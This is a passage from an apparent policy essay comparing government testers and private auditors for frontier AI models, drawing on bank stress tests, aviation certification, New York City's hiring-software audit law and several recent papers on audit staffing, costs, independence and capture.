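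The effect of the American test is hard to separate from that of the Treasury's promise. The promise made the banks safer whatever the test found, and might have calmed investors by itself. The economy also began to recover in mid-2009.

AI testers could copy the detailed reporting. If a laboratory published results for each type of attack, a hospital could use them to set a stricter standard than the laboratory's. Testers might also gain credibility by naming systems that fail, as the American supervisors did with more than half the banks. But share prices measure the confidence of professionals with money at stake, and the public is unlikely to read 3,000 figures about a chatbot. Bank supervisors also had a legal right to see the accounts, and they could base a pass mark on an accepted measure, the ratio of capital to risky assets.

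The Treasury could have made any of the ten banks safer overnight with money, but developers may not know how to fix an AI model that fails a safety test, however much they spend. The closest equivalent to the Treasury's promise would be a binding commitment, made before the test, to keep a failed model off the market until it passes.

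## Government testers compared with private auditors

Public officials ran the bank stress tests, while private firms audited the factories in Gujarat. Governments can choose either arrangement for AI, or divide the work. In polls, Americans prefer independent experts as testers, but that doesn't show who would do the job well.

### When other industries use public testers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Someone has to design each audit, collect the evidence and judge it. That can be a public body, a private firm appointed by the public body, a private firm chosen by the company being audited, or the company's own staff.

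From these cases they derive three steps for choosing an auditor. A government should first ask how critical the audit is, meaning how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify the company's claims and how sensitive the information is. If these are high, independence matters most, and a public body or its appointee should do the audit. The government should then ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. This matters more when an audit is less critical or when there are many audits to do. American regulators can't test every new radio device, for example, so they leave that to private laboratories and check the laboratories. Finally, the government should choose an auditor based on the answers to both questions.

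Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should test advanced AI for the most serious dangers themselves, especially where testers need to look inside a model or handle secrets. Private auditors under public supervision could check how a company is run, examine most of its security and run standard benchmarks. By this logic, a private laboratory could test the welfare office's document software, because the method is simple and the results would be of little use to a criminal.

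The logic describes how governments divide the work, not whether the division succeeds. Some of the measurements behind it are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. It also can't settle on its own how to divide the work for AI. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the industry and audit conditions, Stein and colleagues scored credit ratings at 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66. They scored advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86 because nobody knew how dangerous it would become. UK AISI's hacking results since then make the upper part of that range more plausible, at least for cybersecurity.

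Public involvement can also be weaker than it looks. Stein and colleagues rank aviation second of the nine for public involvement, with about 1,800 federal staff working on audits. Yet the regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from managers.

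### How many staff a public tester needs

Stein and colleagues estimated the staff needed for AI by dividing the number of public audit staff in each industry by that industry's revenue. They then scaled the result to the American generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Equivalent for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
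| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of people, and call this a first approximation. I put little weight on the exact numbers. The nuclear row multiplies a team of 40 by at least 30, so a small error in the team's size or the industry's revenue changes the answer a lot. Revenue is also a poor guide to workload. If the AI industry's revenue grew to $100 billion, the aviation row would give 2,400 to 3,600 staff, even if the same few companies released about as many models as before.

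A second estimate in the paper is based on the work each evaluation requires. Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated how many people each task would take for one model if the risks turned out to be high. Their ranges for testing the model add up to between 45 and 430 person-months. UK AISI's roughly 100 technical staff supply about 1,200 person-months a year, enough for between three and 27 such evaluations if they did nothing else. That makes the institute about big enough under the optimistic estimates but far too small under the pessimistic ones.

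CAISI falls well short by either estimate. Stein and colleagues cite a market salary of up to $182,000 for a deep learning engineer. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million a year would pay about 55 engineers, with nothing left for computing or offices. It can borrow specialists from other agencies, but they have other jobs to go back to.

Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testers partly with industry fees. A levy of 0.4% on $25 billion of revenue would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. The levy would have to be compulsory, or developers could threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

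### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that private organisations should do most of the auditing, with governments setting the rules and supervising them. Its main reason is that governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and keep experts, and they adapt slowly when the technology changes. Private auditing also avoids giving a single institution power over all AI oversight. This argument is stronger now that the White House has so much control over CAISI.

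The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. They would read board minutes and records of safety decisions, interview staff, and look at systems used only inside the company. A test of a finished model can't show whether managers overruled the safety team. Accountants and lawyers already handle secrets of this kind under confidentiality agreements, and a company may well be more willing to open its files to private auditors than to a government agency.

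Not every audit would go equally deep. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, with very uncertain prices.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work for a few weeks, largely trusting what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Gather direct evidence for months and repeat some of the company's tests | Long-running concealment, problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
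| 3 | Monitor the company continuously for years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Add tamper-evident records, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

It recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. The highest level wasn't technically feasible in January 2026.

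At these prices, CAISI's entire budget would pay for about ten level 2 audits a year. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in roughly two years of testing. If it had $10 million a year and spent all of it on evaluations, each cost about $500,000 on average, which is the price of a level 1 audit. Private auditors would not obviously be cheaper for the same depth of work.

Private auditors do not yet have more staff than government testers. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide, including those at government institutes, specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier models. METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. UK AISI has more than both combined. Private firms could probably grow faster if demand rose, because they can pay more. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations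 that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain business from its proposals.

### Whether private audits make companies more credible

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, credible audits would give investors and customers better grounds for confidence, and give companies that pass an advantage over their rivals. The claim is plausible, but the paper's sources do not fully support it.

The paper cites an investor bulletin called *Why Audits Matter* to show that auditing has become a normal part of entering the market in other sectors. The bulletin comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises American financial auditors and so is not neutral on the value of audits. The paper also cites Raji and Buolamwini's study of face analysis software as evidence that outside assessment gets problems fixed. But the academics who tested the software published each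 company's errors under its name, which a confidential audit wouldn't do. The paper's other examples are flaws that CAISI and UK AISI found, so they support government testing at least as well as private auditing.

Financial auditing, the comparison the paper uses most, offers mixed support. The PCAOB reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022. A deficiency usually means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Investors continued to rely on audited accounts, so audits can evidently be credible even when they aren't very good.

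There is also little evidence about which AI auditing methods work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that most existing approaches have not been empirically tested for usability or effectiveness. They designed a method in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people a system affects, then scores each stage of the system's development against a list of good practices. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found problems specific to each system, but didn't try to show that a better process leads to better results for the people affected, and two cases would have been too few to show it.

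### Payment, access and capture

The best-supported objection to private auditors is that companies usually choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported much more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it had been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for advice.

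Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a firm that worked only for the five major American developers and earned equal amounts from them would get 20% of its income from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the difficulty and calls for urgent research into other ways of paying, such as through insurers or an industry levy. But it would forbid payment by the audited company only from level 3 upwards, so the audits it recommends today could still have the flaw that Gujarat removed.

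Neither private auditors nor government testers currently have a legal right of access. Private auditors work under contracts that are mostly confidential, and a developer can decline to renew one after a critical report. Some developers don't name the outside evaluators they use. A legislature could give either kind of tester a right of access, though it would probably be more comfortable giving it to officials.

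Fear of lawsuits is a bigger problem for private auditors than for government testers. A developer whose share price fell after an unfavorable audit might sue, and the auditor would usually be a much smaller company. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check. It suggests legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

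Auditing standards are also uneven. Several evaluation organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, which is voluntary, covers areas such as disclosing conflicts of interest and not letting payment depend on the findings. Until someone enforces a common standard, a developer can look for a lenient auditor, as bond issuers have shopped around for ratings.

A government tester can become too close to the industry even if it takes no fees from developers. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. An official who hopes to join a developer has a reason to test it leniently. Requiring a gap between working for a tester and working for a developer would help, but it would also shrink an already small pool of candidates. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which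 lead auditors can't own shares in the company they audit, while other specialists can if they disclose it. That seems reasonable for government testers too.

### What a tester needs to be independent

An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask who decides what to test and who controls the computers, data, funding and model access needed for the test. They count an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgement, publish freely, run and repeat the tests, and keep operating over time.

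The evidence comes from 12 evaluation projects in Africa and the published joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record that it ran any models. There is also no record that Canada, a much richer country, ran models in any of the exercises, so poverty can't be the whole explanation.

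African researchers who designed a test but depended on others for all the resources had partial independence at most. The two projects with high independence controlled both the design and the resources. One of them used a university's own hardware and some paid cloud computing, without outside funding, so a narrow test can be independent without costing much. Adan and colleagues point out that their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, so the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition. They also studied only 12 projects.

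The framework is still useful for comparing public and private testers. METR and UK AISI design their own tests, but both need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. When CAISI downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, it controls both the test and the model. It therefore depends least on developers when it tests the foreign models that the political leaders it answers to most want it to criticise.

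### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory private audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers who use software to screen or rank job applicants. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants that they use the software.

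The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If the software recommends 40% of men and 28% of women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.7. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software, though it might worry about a discrimination lawsuit.

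For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. An employer that says its recruiters always make up their own minds can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't see enough of its hiring to check. A missing report might mean that the employer doesn't use such software, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

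That discretion makes the scheme largely performative, even if the individual audits are accurate. The city can say that it requires bias audits of hiring software, but an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The published reports will therefore tend to come from employers with better ratios, and applicants can't infer much from a missing report, just as they can't from a missing label.

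Enforcement didn't make up for this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three quarters went to the wrong place. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same companies.

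The law seems to have failed because employers could decide whether to submit their software for testing, not because the auditors were private. A government laboratory would have had just as little to do under the same conditions. A law on frontier models could avoid this problem by defining which models it covers in a way that outsiders can apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier system as one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Anyone can roughly check that for a released model, but not for one that a company keeps to itself.

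### Certifying results instead of models

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent certification as a commercial reward for good behaviour. It compares the AI market to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for a good one. A company that spends heavily on safety looks much like one that only advertises it. Voluntarily publishing weaknesses can even hurt the more honest company, because rivals and lawyers can use the information against it.

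Investors seem to want help assessing AI risks. In a 2026 survey cited in the proposal, 73% of 56 venture capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is very small, and the survey doesn't show that a certificate would be accurate.

Unusually, the proposal would require a system to show good results in real use as well as meet basic rules. To qualify, the owner of the welfare office's software would need evidence that claimants got the right money, perhaps sooner than before, and not just that the software read 97.4% of documents correctly. These results are closer to what claimants care about, but much harder to establish. The certifier would have to compare the office with similar ones that didn't use the software, and the long dispute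 over restaurant grades in Los Angeles shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong.

Evidence from real use is also available only after release. Certification could suit a hospital's diagnostic software, which does one job for years, but it can't replace testing before release whether a new model can break into company networks.

### Mixed designs

Most current proposals would have private firms do the work under government authority. A House bill from July 2026, for example, provides for accredited auditors. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing it gives the rest a reason to be careful, but developers can still choose the most lenient accredited firm.

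The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would deal with that problem directly by assigning auditors to developers. The auditors would then resemble the publicly appointed firms in Stein and colleagues' scheme. The Gujarat trial can't show whether assignment alone would be enough, because it also changed how auditors were paid and checked.

Somebody would also have to check the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It could pay more than a government department while keeping some public authority. The 40% deficiency rate in financial audits is a reason to expect only modest results from such a body, although the rate is known only because of the PCAOB's inspections.

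In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a larger role for the state. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies have bent regulation to their own advantage, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't bear.

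The objection is partly right about fixed costs. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for Anthropic but would use 5% of the money raised by a start-up with $20 million in funding. Exempting companies far behind the frontier would remove most of that burden. Sacks's charge applies less well to the waiting period, because the delay would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, which could easily be Anthropic.

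Evaluators inside companies pose a different risk of capture. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear plants and in the largest banks, where they see problems that an occasional visitor would miss. But people who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems the way the staff do. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two would reduce that risk, though it would also sacrifice some of the inside knowledge that made them useful.
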